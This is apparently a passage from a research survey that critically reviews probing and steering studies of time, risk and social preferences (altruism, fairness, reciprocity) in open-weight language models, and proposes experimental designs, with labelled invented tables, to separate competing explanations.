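Some of layers 17 to 35 also carry information about arithmetic errors, which suggests that these layers are not dedicated to time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by writing 1,250 chains of arithmetic steps, some with deliberate mistakes such as being off by one. In layers 19 to 31, a probe could tell with about 95 percent accuracy whether the chain contained an error so far. The probe used a direction at right angles to the one for time.

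The right angle is only weak evidence that the two are separate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first compressed the activations to 50 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.14 in size. The cosines they list were all below 0.1. The time probe also predicted errors better than chance at several layers, with 73 percent accuracy at layer 10, so the two kinds of information overlap in some way that the angle doesn't measure.

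The result is good evidence against a region dedicated to time preference, but the region could still contain a dedicated direction. The result also comes only from probes, so we don't know whether the model uses the information about errors.

In a second experiment, which did include patching, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the model whether goals such as cooking a warm dinner for the family or becoming a top chef in the city were short-term or long-term. This task doesn't involve preferences, because each question has a correct answer. Yet the attention step of layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention step, excluding layer 0, where patching just swaps the words of the goal.

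This step may therefore handle time spans in general, whether the model is choosing or classifying, or it may do something broader, such as carrying the answer to any two-option question to the final token. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that a shared readout of decisions could explain the overlap. Patching the same step in questions about colours or animals would help to settle this, since the same effect there would mean that the step has no special connection to time.

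### Are the models patient?

A component for time preference should correspond to some regularity in how the model chooses, and the behavioural tests found less of it than the internal measurements might suggest. On the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, Qwen3-4B had a discount rate of 0.0025 a day and Qwen3-8B one of 0.0016, both well below the human rate of about 0.013. (These are the standard versions, which can also reason before answering.)

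Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later payment in each of the 27 questions until the model changed its answer. Measured this way, Qwen3-4B's median discount rate was 0.018, higher than the human figure. When the researchers asked the model to reason first, it changed its answer in only 10 of the questions, even though the later payment could rise to 20 times the immediate one. In one, it took $31 today over $620 in a week and cited the need for immediate access to the money. That choice implies a discount rate above 2.7 a day, and no single value of k describes all of these answers.

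The deadline test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the same model as the patching experiments. The model chose between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum in 10 years, with a deadline of one, two or five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive before the deadline, but the model picked the larger sum in 47 to 53 percent of cases.

These percentages are close to what guessing would produce because the model mostly picked whichever option came first. It chose the same payoff in both orders in at most 6 percent of cases. Without a deadline, it picked the later payoff 96 percent of the time, and order had little effect. Several commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, met nearly all of these deadlines.

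The model's activations distinguish a deadline of one year from one of ten, but for deadlines of one to five years its choice depends almost entirely on the order of the options. The model can therefore represent a time span while barely using it to choose. Its failure to respect the deadline is weak evidence about its patience, because that failure is an error at any discount rate.

### Moving the indifference point

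Mráz and Shenk provide the best evidence that a direction learned from short-term and long-term text also affects patience. They first tested their vector on new questions of the same type. Without steering, Qwen3-32B chose the long-term option 77 percent of the time. Steering toward the short term at layer 44 lowered that share to 34 percent, and steering toward the long term at the same layer raised it to 93 percent. Random vectors of the same length changed the share by at most 5.6 percentage points.

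Mráz and Shenk then tested the vector on a task that it had not been built on. In each prompt, a user who had been offered one sum now or another sum later asked the model which to choose. The delays ranged from an hour to ten years, and the later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one. From the answers, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent. The table shows these estimates, averaged over all delays, for steering at layer 40.

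| Steering | Later sum needed to match $100 now | Share of answers that chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | $834 | 36% |
| None | $267 | 55% |
| Toward the long term | $112 | 80% |

The differences were largest at long delays. When the wait was ten years, the model always took the immediate money if it was steered toward the short term, even when the later sum was 100 times larger. When it was steered toward the long term, it needed less than about 1.8 times as much money to choose to wait. For comparison, someone with a human discount rate of 0.013 a day would need about 48 times as much.

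The strongest push was more than a third as long as a typical activation, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because nearly all the answers were still clear recommendations, and random vectors of the same length had smaller effects with no consistent sign. The result also partly meets the test of carrying over to new tasks, since the training questions were mostly about plans and priorities and the new ones were about sums of money.

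The vector also affected travel planning, which has no obvious connection to patience. Mráz and Shenk tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model writes complete multi-day itineraries, and measured the share of commonsense checks the plans passed. Moderate steering toward the long term raised this share, while steering toward the short term or very strongly toward the long term lowered it.

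Planning a trip involves thinking ahead, but not giving up a reward now for a larger one later, so we wouldn't expect better itineraries if the vector changed only the discount rate. The improvement makes more sense if the vector also makes the model more systematic, as long-term answers in the training questions often were. Mráz and Shenk don't know which checks changed, and they accept that the vector may capture a general style of short-term or long-term answers.

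### Preferring later rewards or representing long time spans

Even a clean change in a model's choices about money could come from a change in its time preference or in its representation of time. The hyperbolic formula divides a delayed sum by 1 + kD, so the discount rate k and the delay D matter only through their product. Halving k from 0.013 raises the value of $100 in 30 days from about $72 to about $84, and so does keeping k the same and making the model treat the 30 days as 15. Halving k therefore leads to the same choices about delayed sums as making the model treat every delay as half as long.

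To test whether a vector changes only the model's time preference or makes delays seem shorter, researchers could steer the model while asking it about time itself. For example, they could ask how many weeks there are in 30 days, or whether learning to cook one dish is a short-term goal. Steering should distort at least some of these answers if the vector makes delays seem shorter, but not if it changes only the preference. The classification task of Rios-Sialer and colleagues already contains suitable questions, but neither study reports steering a model on questions like these.

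A third possibility is that the vector makes the model favour whatever comes later, regardless of its value. Bills would be a good way to test this. Suppose the user can pay $100 now or $150 in a year. With k = 0.001, the later bill is equivalent to paying about $110 today, so a patient person pays now. With k = 0.013, it is equivalent to paying about $26 today, so an impatient person pays later. If steering toward the long term makes the model more patient, it should recommend paying sooner, but if steering only makes it favour later dates, it should recommend paying later. The money questions in both studies involved only gains, for which the two explanations make the same prediction.

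Offering the same amount now or later would also help, because patience gives no reason to wait for the same sum. In one case, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, without any steering, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had at once. They had asked it to take the role of a heroin user in treatment, and it reasoned that waiting might help with impulse control. Mráz and Shenk included equal amounts in their questions, but the formula behind their indifference estimates gives them only about 0.1 percent of the weight, so the estimates would barely change if a steered model preferred to wait for no extra money.

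These tests would still not rule out a change in risk attitude, which can also alter a measured discount rate. They also wouldn't fully separate patience from a habit of giving answers that sound farsighted, since a model with that habit might recommend paying the bill early only because it sounds prudent.

A better starting point would be a vector built from the model's own choices with the delay held constant. Researchers could present the same offer in many wordings, average the activations when the model leans toward waiting, and subtract the average when it leans toward taking the money sooner. Lee and colleagues used a similar comparison for bets. Since the amounts and the delay would be the same in both sets, the vector could not come from a difference in the time spans mentioned. If adding it made the model wait for larger sums and removing it made the model's usual choices less patient,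 that would be much stronger evidence for a time preference component.

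## Do altruism, fairness and reciprocity have components of their own?

Researchers can make small open-weight models share more money or cooperate more often by changing their activations, and some of these changes carry over from one game to several others. It is harder to tell which social preference has changed, because altruism, a dislike of inequality and a habit of splitting things in half can all lead to the same offer in a dictator game. Reciprocity is also hard to identify because many of the games in these experiments give the model no earlier behaviour to respond to.

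### Features that change dictator-game offers

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed of these searches, in Llama-3.1-8B. To measure an offer, they took the model's ten most likely next tokens, kept the valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability. With no assigned role, the model gave away 46.4 percent of its money, compared with about 28 percent for people in similar experiments. It gave 49.1 percent when assigned the role of a "generous" decision maker and 22.1 percent when assigned that of a "selfish" one.

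Zhang and colleagues selected 2,048 sparse autoencoder features from this contrast, or 0.024 percent of the total. These features are most common around layer 20. To characterise them, the researchers recorded which were active on 180 questions from six standard benchmarks. Three benchmarks test fairly direct judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and three require reasoning in steps, such as school arithmetic. They call the 327 features whose activity is most skewed toward direct judgements "System 1" features and the 328 most skewed toward reasoning "System 2" features, after psychologists' terms for intuitive and deliberate thought. They stress that the names describe only which kind of question the features are active on.

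They then patched feature values from each role into the other. Patching these 655 features had nearly the same effect as patching all 2,048, and most of the effect came from the System 2 group. When the model had the generous role, giving the System 2 features their values from the selfish role lowered its offer by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the roles. Patching the System 1 features lowered the offer by 1.0 point, and patching a random set of the unclassified features lowered it by 0.6. The reverse patches raised offers under the selfish role. The System 2 features are therefore partly necessary and partly sufficient for the difference between the roles.

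Zhang and colleagues also checked which output words each feature makes more likely, and sorted the features with a handmade word list. Some features matched words about strategy. They labelled two thirds of these as self-interest, for promoting words such as "zero" and "minimal", and one third as fairness, for promoting words such as "split" and "equal". Other features matched words for feelings, mostly negative ones such as "hate" and "sad". Patching the strategy features changed offers substantially, while patching the emotional ones had little effect.

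A problem with these labels is that the answer in this game is a number. The self-interest list includes "0", and the fairness list includes "40", "50" and "60". One System 2 feature in layer 28 mainly promotes "zero", "0" and "Zero", and another in layer 23 promotes "split", "50" and "Split". Some of the features may therefore represent the amount the model is about to give. If so, patching them would change the offer without showing why the model chose it. Such features would plausibly also be active on arithmetic questions, which is one of the criteria for placing a feature in the System 2 group.

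The placebo questions only partly address this. Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features into a steering vector and tried it on the three Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles. In one, the model has to find the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering barely changed the answers, so the vector doesn't simply make all numbers larger. But each puzzle has a correct answer, which steering may not easily change, and in none of them does the model choose how to divide something. A better control would have the model divide $100 with no other player involved, as in the risk and time tasks on which they also tried the vector.

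### Concern for the other player or an equal split?

With no role assigned, adding the vector moved offers in the dictator game toward half, and subtracting it moved them toward zero. Adding it also raised contributions in the public goods game. In the trust game, the model played the investor and sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with the vector added and 2.8 percent with the vector subtracted.

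All of this is what we would expect from a vector for altruism, but the ultimatum game isn't. Adding the vector also raised the lowest offer that the model would accept as a responder. An altruist never refuses an offer, so making a responder more altruistic can't raise her minimum. A stronger dislike of inequality can. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the lowest acceptable offer out of $100 is

s = 100α / (1 + 2α)

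where α measures how much the responder minds being behind. The minimum is about $17 at α = 0.25, $33 at α = 1 and $43 at α = 3.

The model might also simply tend to name half of whatever total the prompt mentions. Dictator games with a transfer multiplier help separate these explanations. In one version, each dollar the dictator gives up becomes 25 cents for the other player, and in another it becomes $4. The table shows what three simple choosers would do with $100.

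| Chooser | Ordinary dictator game | Each $1 becomes 25 cents | Each $1 becomes $4 | Lowest offer accepted as responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist (θ = 0.5) | gives $0 | gives $0 | gives $100 | $0 |
| Dislikes inequality (α = 1, β = 0.9) | gives $50 | gives $80 | gives $20 | $33 |
| Always names half | gives $50 | gives $50 | gives $50 | $50 |

The altruist gives when giving is cheap. The chooser who dislikes inequality gives more when giving is expensive, because making the payoffs equal requires giving away $80 in the first version, which leaves both players with $20, but only $20 in the second, which leaves both with $80.

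Zhang and colleagues report that adding the vector raised transfers at both multipliers, with similar results at multipliers from 0.1 to 10. A dislike of unequal payoffs does not easily explain this. At a multiplier of 10, the payoffs are equal when the dictator gives about $9, so a stronger dislike of inequality should raise the transfer only if the unsteered model gives less than that. This seems unlikely because the model gives 46 percent in the ordinary game, although its giving may change with the multiplier. Simple altruism does not easily explain the result at a multiplier of 0.1, where the dictator would have to value the other player's money more than ten times as much as her own.

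A pull toward half of the sum in the prompt fits the direction of all these results, including the responder's. The model may be applying a norm of equal division to that sum without accounting for what each player ends up with. This would not be surprising, since the model had to answer with a single number and could not work out the payoffs first.

The dictator results alone don't rule out altruism, because some altruists would give the same share at every multiplier. For example, someone with the utility function ln(own payoff) + θ ln(other's payoff) always gives a share of θ/(1 + θ), which is half when θ = 1. But such a person wouldn't turn down low offers either, so the ultimatum result still counts against altruism. Where the steered transfers settle would be more decisive. Transfers near $80 and $20 would indicate a concern for equal payoffs, and transfers near $50 in both versions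 would indicate a pull toward half. Of these additional games, the paper's text gives averages only for the trust game.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built another altruism vector, which is less open to this objection. They used Qwen 2.5-7B and 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers. For each dilemma, they elicited altruistic and self-interested answers with ten instructions, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 20. The vector raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55. Neither a dislike of inequality nor a habit of halving explains an average above $50. The vector's effect also carries over to a new kind of task, since the dilemmas were not economic games.

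The $55 came from fairly strong steering, just below the range where the text often became incoherent, so the vector may have changed more than altruism. Sun and Zhang had the model make offers in the ultimatum game but not respond to them. Steering the model as it responds to offers would be a useful test, because a vector for altruism should not raise the lowest offer the model accepts.

The two altruism vectors may also represent different things. In Llama, the word "generous" raised offers by only 2.7 points while "selfish" lowered them by 24.3, so the contrast mostly captures the difference between a selfish role and the model's usual behaviour. In Qwen, answers under self-interested instructions looked much like those with no instruction, so the contrast mostly captures what altruistic instructions add. Subtracting a little of the vector from Qwen lowered offers slightly, but subtracting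 more raised them again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness and altruism may not be opposite ends of one direction.

### Cooperation and the words for it

Other researchers have looked for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

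In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of this game against copies of themselves. When the models answered without reasoning first, three with 32 to 72 billion parameters always cooperated, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. To see how the choice develops, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the model's final multiplication to the activations at earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. In the 8B model, "Defect" was more likely than "Cooperate" through layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95 percent at layer 30 and fell back to 39 percent at the last layer. They call the late rise a cooperative override. It also appeared in the two larger models they examined, where more of it remained at the last layer.

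The paper's table doesn't support its claim that these final probabilities rank the three models by how much they cooperate when they reason step by step. Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperation, 82 percent, yet it settled on mutual defection when it reasoned. The probabilities better match the choices the models made without reasoning, since both larger models always cooperated in that condition.

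Lekeas and Stamatopoulos couldn't trace the override to individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step. Disabling the five heads in the 8B model that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperation by 4 percentage points. To check that the method worked, they disabled all 32 heads of layer 10, which changed the probability by 22 points. The override therefore doesn't depend much on those five heads, but it could depend on others.

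A single direction had a much larger effect. Adding it at three layers raised the probability of cooperation from 39 percent to 51 at a strength of 5, 82 at a strength of 10 and 97 at a strength of 15. At a strength of −5, the probability was below 1 percent. The text was already visibly worse at a strength of 10, so they also tried a gentler intervention called clamping. It sets the reading along the unit vector v to a fixed value c and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

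h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

They did this only at the last token in layer 22. As c went from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 percent, and the text stayed fluent.

The original direction, a mean difference between two sets of prompts, did not replicate. Repeating the calculation on three new samples gave directions that were almost identical to each other but nearly at a right angle to the original. Clamping along them had little effect, with the probability of cooperation never exceeding 51 percent at c = 30. The original direction clearly controls the choice, but the contrast between the prompts doesn't explain what it represents.

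Results from the stag hunt, a coordination game, give a reason to doubt that the direction represents cooperation. Two players who both hunt stag earn 4 points each, a player who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone earns nothing. Hunting stag is the cooperative choice, but adding the direction moved the model toward hare. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count this as evidence that the direction transfers and isn't tied to the word "Defect". A general preference for cooperation would have moved the model toward stag.

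The wording of the game matters even more. With "Cooperate" and "Defect" replaced by "Circle" and "Square" and the game described as a neutral task, the three larger models cooperated only 36 to 52 percent of the time, and the late rise disappeared from the 8B model. In six random games with the same conflict between private and common interest, the three larger models cooperated at most 39 percent of the time. A concern for the other player's payoff should have remained after the labels changed, since the payoffs still showed who gained and who lost. The rise was present in the 8B model before its developers trained it to follow instructions, so the association with the word "Cooperate" probably comes from ordinary text.

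Labels may also explain some of the results in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025). Its prompts present the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between two investments, with "project green" for cooperation and "project blue" for defection. Chojnacki steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with thousands of individual sparse autoencoder features and measured how often each model would defect in the fourth round. Features for the words "green" and "blue" had large effects, as expected, and so did a feature for the environment in both Llama and Gemma models. The paper describes the environment as an unexpected concept that the models share, but a simpler explanation is that people often call environmentally friendly projects "green".

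The feature that Chojnacki considers most promising responds to phrases such as "good faith" and "bad faith" in Llama-3-8B. The model defected 47 percent of the time when steered one way and 75 percent when steered the other. The unsteered model defected about 70 percent of the time, so steering reduced defection by about 23 percentage points, not the 28 given in the abstract. It is unclear which direction reduced defection, because the 47 percent comes from adding the feature in the paper's main text and from subtracting it in the appendix. Among thousands of features, some with fitting names will change the model's choice for reasons unrelated to those names. A feature for "trust" in Gemma 2B changed defection by only 3 points.

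### Has anyone isolated reciprocity?

None of these experiments isolates reciprocity. In a trust game, the trustee can reveal reciprocity by deciding how much to send back, but Zhang and colleagues tested their vector only on the investor, who moves before the trustee has done anything. An investor might send more because she cares about the trustee, expects more money back, or minds the risk less. Sun and Zhang found that a model's expectations are partly distinct from its own behaviour. Their separate vector for expecting altruism from others had a larger effect than the ordinary altruism vector on the model's predictions of what others would give.

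Chojnacki's design could distinguish reciprocity from cooperating whatever the partner does, because the prompts covered all 64 possible histories of three rounds. The partner has just cooperated in half of them and just defected in the other half. A feature for reciprocity should widen or narrow the difference in defection between the two halves. The "good faith" feature changed defection fairly steadily within nearly every history, which suggests a general shift toward one option. But the headline figures are averages over all 64 histories, so they can't be used to tell whether the difference changed too.

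Even behaviour that depends on the partner can have causes other than reciprocity. The larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested always cooperated with each other but soon defected against Llama-3-8B, which defects. This looks like reciprocity, but a selfish player could do the same, since cooperating with a defector earns nothing and cooperating with a cooperator may keep a profitable arrangement going. Someone who dislikes inequality would also behave this way, even in a single round. With β = 0.5, she values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting at 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so she cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating would put her 5 points behind, so she defects. Her choice depends on the payoffs and on what she expects the partner to do, regardless of whether the partner is kind.

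A language model might also repeat text from its prompt. With the neutral labels, Llama-3-8B put 85 to 93 percent of its probability on the action repeated in the game history. It could have been responding to the partner, continuing its own earlier moves, or copying a frequent word.

Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector comes closest to reciprocity, since forgiving someone means responding less harshly to an unkind act. They tested it in situations such as a trust game with a partner who had previously returned nothing, and a game in which the model could pay $5 to take $15 from someone who had taken more than a fair share. With the vector added, a language model rated the model's answers as more forgiving. But the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust games, the punishment game and a game about choosing a partner. In the trust games, it wrote about rebuilding confidence through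 small steps and sent around $30.

Even if the choices had become more forgiving, that would not have shown a change in reciprocity. In most of the situations the partner had done something wrong, and no matching version had a partner who had behaved well, so a model that sends more after a betrayal may be more forgiving or may be more generous to everyone. One situation offered two partners, one who had returned half of the tripled money in the past and one who had returned nothing. Sending more to the first partner could be reciprocity, but it is also the better investment.

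Their altruism vector may also contain some reciprocity, with a negative sign. One of the five instructions for self-interested answers is to stress "the importance of reciprocity and fair exchange". They subtract the average for these answers, so adding the vector might make the model less reciprocal as well as more generous.

### A test for a reciprocity component

A reciprocity component should change how strongly a model's response depends on its partner's last act, without changing the model's average generosity. In a simple test, the partner first divides $100 with the model, giving it either $50 or $10. The model then divides another $100 with the same partner. The game ends there, so the model has nothing to gain from rewarding or punishing the partner. The table shows invented results for two interventions.

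| Intervention | Model's gift after receiving $50 | Model's gift after receiving $10 | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45 | $25 | $35 | $20 |
| On an altruism component | $60 | $40 | $50 | $20 |
| On a reciprocity component | $55 | $15 | $35 | $40 |

The $20 difference without any intervention may not all be reciprocity. A model that received only $10 is poorer than its partner, and may keep more of the second sum to even things out. A second version of the game can separate the two motives by having a random device make the first division, as in Blount's ultimatum experiment. The payoffs are the same, but the partner has been neither kind nor unkind. If the model's gifts then differ by $6, the remaining $14 is a response to what the partner chose to do. An intervention on reciprocity should change the $14 but not the $6.

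The method in *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025) would be a good way to find candidate components. Ma randomly varied four details of a dictator game: the age and gender of the character that the model played, whether the instructions described giving or taking, and whether the players would meet afterwards. Because the variation was random, the effects of the other details average out of each detail's mean-difference vector. These vectors represent circumstances that might affect giving, not altruism itself. Randomly varying the partner's last act as well would give a vector for that act. Models probably represent such acts, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could tell from every layer of Llama-3-8B whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting.

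Ordinary steering with this vector may miss reciprocity, however. Suppose the reading p along it is 1 after a kind act and −1 after an unkind one, and later layers turn it into a gift of 35 + 10p dollars. This gives the $45 and $25 gifts in the first row of the table. Adding 0.5 to p raises both gifts by $5, which looks like altruism. Doubling p changes the gifts to $55 and $15, and setting it to zero makes both $35. A researcher therefore needs to multiply the reading as well as add to it.

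Adding a constant vector can still work if later layers combine it with the record of what the partner did. Similarly, the constant vector that Wang and colleagues trained for risk changed Gemma's choice only when a trigger phrase was present. A candidate vector for reciprocity could come from comparing prompts that tell the model to treat people as they have treated it with prompts that tell it to treat everyone alike, and averaging the difference over kind and unkind partners.

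Multiplying p might also change how the model represents the partner's behaviour, making a stingy partner seem even stingier. To check, researchers could ask the steered model how much the partner gave and what the partner would probably give someone else. If those answers stay the same while the model's gifts move further apart, the intervention has changed how the model responds to the partner's behaviour, not just how it represents it.

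## Does changing one preference change the others?

The most direct evidence that economic preferences are linked inside language models comes from Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*. They report that steering several models toward risk seeking also made them more patient, but barely changed how they divided money with another player. This suggests that risk and time preferences share a component that is separate from social preferences. The same results could also come from a change in how the models value money, without any change in their patience.

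### A risk direction that also affects patience

Leng and Nguyen first gave the models standard questions about gambles, delayed payments and the dictator game. The models avoided risk and discounted later rewards, as people do. The researchers then wrote contrasting prompts to elicit risk-averse or risk-seeking answers, and used them to train a sparse linear probe, which gives most of the numbers in an activation a weight of zero. The probe's direction, which they call a risk axis, reliably ordered the models' choices between lotteries. Finally, they steered the models a small distance along this axis.

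Steering toward risk seeking lowered the discount rate implied by the models' choices, and steering toward risk aversion raised it. In the dictator game, the same steering only weakly increased selfish allocations, and the effect varied from model to model. Leng and Nguyen conclude that the risk axis also controls time preference and that models encode social motives in largely separate subspaces.

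Their one-page conference abstract from 2025 contains no model names or effect sizes. The abstract of a later talk, *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (Leng, 2026), reports the same results and also omits these details. Neither abstract gives enough information to calculate a specificity ratio, so the discount rate may have moved much less than the lottery choices did, or just as much.

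The claim that the axis is one-dimensional also needs more support. A probe that predicts a single label always yields a single direction, however many dimensions the model uses to represent risk. The evidence would be stronger if adding a second direction hardly improved predictions of lottery choices.

Leng and Nguyen write that their steering result reverses the human pattern, in which more risk-averse people are also more patient. The full title of the 2025 abstract ends with "Mirrors Human Biases", which is consistent with this result if the biases are just the risk aversion and discounting from the first stage. The title of the 2026 talk omits those words, and in the talk Leng suggests that models link risk and patience differently from people.

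### How curvature can look like patience

Researchers infer discount rates from choices, and the results depend on what they assume about the utility of money.

Suppose a chooser discounts utility by 10 percent a year, and her utility is the square root of money. For her, $100 in a year has a utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as $81 now. If her utility became linear, $100 in a year would be worth $90 now. An analyst who assumed linear utility throughout would calculate a yearly discount factor of 0.81 before the change and 0.90 after it, and would wrongly conclude that she had become more patient, when only the curvature of her utility had changed.

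A steering vector that only straightened a model's utility curve would make the model less averse to risk, so it would accept more gambles, and would also make it appear more patient. These are the two main effects that Leng and Nguyen report.

It could even produce the third. Suppose the chooser in the dictator game gives the other player's utility half the weight of her own. If both players have square-root utility, she gives away $20 of $100, because that maximises √(own payoff) + 0.5 × √(other's payoff). If both have linear utility, she gives nothing, because each dollar is worth twice as much to her if she keeps it. The table shows the same chooser in all three tasks, with her patience and her concern for the other player held constant.

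| Task | Square-root utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount worth as much as a coin flip for $100 | $25 | $50 |
| Amount now worth as much as $100 in a year | $81 | $90 |
| Gift out of $100 in the dictator game | $20 | $0 |

How much a change in curvature affects giving depends on how much the chooser cares about the other player. If she weighs both utilities equally, she gives $50 with square-root utility or any milder curve of the same kind. Many models offer close to half, so a change in curvature might hardly affect their offers, and it would affect some models more than others. A weak effect that varies between models is therefore poor evidence that social preferences have their own subspace.

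Many studies of language models assume linear utility. *LLM economicus?* (2024), for example, fitted the formula x/(1 + kd) to choices about sums of up to $1,000 and delays of a month to 50 years. It concluded that every model tested discounted the future more strongly than people do. Some of that difference could come from how the models value money.

Moderate curvature in the utility function can noticeably change a measured discount rate. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the role of a heroin user, its measured discount rate rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041 a day, a factor of about 1.6. Changing utility from x to roughly x^0.6 would raise the measured rate by the same factor with no change in patience. The role may not have changed curvature, but a shift of this size can't establish that it changed patience.

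### Doubts about payment and a pull toward larger sums

A model that doubts a delayed payment will arrive can seem impatient, but its choices also depend on its risk attitude. If a model with no impatience sees a 90 percent chance that next year's $100 will arrive, the promise is worth $81 to it with square-root utility and $90 with linear utility. Steering the model's risk attitude would therefore change its choices about delayed money, even though the model has no time preference.

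If this is what happened, the two kinds of choice are really linked, because the model uses its risk attitude whenever it evaluates a promise. But the link would depend on the model treating payment as uncertain, so it should weaken or disappear if the prompt stated that a bank already held the money and would certainly pay it out.

The effect may have even less to do with preferences. In a typical question about risk, the gamble has the larger dollar figure, such as a coin flip for $100 against a sure $45. In a typical question about time, the later payment is larger, such as $100 in a year against $81 today. A vector that made the model favor the largest number in the prompt would therefore appear to increase both risk seeking and patience.

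### Designs that could separate the explanations

Economists have addressed the curvature problem in studies of people, and *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) cites two of their methods. Andersen and colleagues (2008) asked the same Danish adults about gambles and about delayed payments, then estimated curvature and discount rates together. The estimated discount rates were significantly lower than those in earlier studies.

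For a steering experiment, this would mean measuring both kinds of choice at each steering strength. The invented results below show why. In each case, steering has made the model risk-neutral, so it treats a coin flip for $100 as worth $50.

| Condition | Coin flip for $100 is worth | $100 in a year is worth | Discount factor assuming linear utility | Discount factor corrected for curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
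| No steering | $25 | $81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Steering, result A | $50 | $85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Steering, result B | $50 | $90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Steering, result C | $50 | $95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

An analyst who assumes linear utility would conclude that patience rises in all three cases. After the correction, it falls in A, stays the same in B and rises in C. A lower implied discount rate alone therefore doesn't show whether patience changed or in which direction, so interpreting Leng and Nguyen's result depends heavily on the missing effect sizes.

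The correction assumes that the same utility curve applies to risky and delayed money, which economists dispute. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) avoid gambles by having people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date at different rates of return. A person with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and linear utility invests nothing at a return of 10 percent, because 1.10 × 0.9 is just below 1, and everything at 20 percent. With square-root utility and the same discount factor, that person would invest $47 out of $100 at the lower return and $49 at the higher one. Researchers can therefore infer the curvature from how sharply the division changes with the return.

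Another option is to make the prizes equal. The model would choose between a certain $100 in a year and some chance of winning $100 today, and the researcher would vary that chance until the model was indifferent. Under expected utility, the chooser in the example is indifferent at a chance of 90 percent whether her utility is linear or curved, because both options lead to the same $100. Curvature also makes no difference if the model discounts the later payment only because it treats that payment as uncertain. It is then indifferent when the chance of winning today equals the probability it assigns to receiving the later payment. Both options also have the same dollar figure.

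If steering toward risk seeking raised the point of indifference from 90 to 95 percent, neither curvature nor a pull toward larger sums could explain the change. The steering vector might still have made the promise seem more reliable or changed how the model treats probabilities. Researchers could test the first possibility by asking the steered model how likely the payment is, and the second by giving it gambles with a single prize and different odds.

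Even if the vector did change patience, the cause could be a flaw in the prompts used to build it rather than a shared mechanism. It would also be useful to test the reverse, by checking whether a vector for patience, such as the one Mráz and Shenk built, changes choices between lotteries. Researchers could also remove the risk axis from an unsteered model and see whether its usual choices about delayed money change. Neither abstract mentions any of these tests, a correction for curvature, or a guarantee of payment.

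### An altruism vector in risk and time tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their altruism vector also changed risk and time choices. They added the vector to Llama-3.1-8B while the model made two decisions that involved no other player. In the risk task, the model divided $100 between a safe asset and a risky one that paid back either double or nothing, with equal probability. In the time task, it divided $100 between today and an investment that returned $1.10 per dollar after a year.

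They describe the results as consistent with evidence that preferences in different domains can be correlated, which implies that steering shifted at least one of the two decisions. They show the outcomes only as curves and do not state the direction or size of any shift, so it is unclear how these side effects compare with the vector's large effect on giving.

The risk task would be hard to interpret in any case. Each dollar in the risky asset returns one dollar on average, so investing more adds uncertainty but no expected value. Under expected utility, even a slightly risk-averse person should invest nothing, a slightly risk-seeking person should invest everything, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent between all amounts, so an investment of $30 or $60 does not correspond to any particular degree of risk aversion. If the asset instead paid back 2.5 times the investment or nothing,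 someone with square-root utility would invest $33, and more cautious people would invest less.

The time task offers only one rate of return, so it can't separate patience from utility curvature. As calculated above, of two equally patient choosers, one could invest $0 and the other $47.

Both tasks also require a whole number between 0 and 100, as the dictator game does. In that game, the vector may move answers toward half of the total when added and toward zero when subtracted. If it does the same in these tasks, subtracting it will lower both investments, and adding it will raise any that started below $50. A researcher could then conclude that altruism, risk-taking and patience rise and fall together, when the vector had only changed which number the model wrote.

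Asking the model how much it would keep, instead of how much it would invest, would test whether its preference changed or its answers were only pulled toward zero. A change in preference should move the investment in the same direction under either wording. A pull toward zero would lower the investment under the original wording but raise it under the new one, because an answer near zero would then mean keeping almost nothing.

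### How these preferences go together in people

People's risk, time and social preferences are correlated, but mostly weakly. In the Global Preference Survey, which covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries, more patient people tended to be somewhat more willing to take risks. The strongest correlations were among altruism, trust and the tendency to return favours. Willingness to punish unkind behaviour was only weakly correlated with any of these, even though punishing unkindness and returning favours are both forms of reciprocity.

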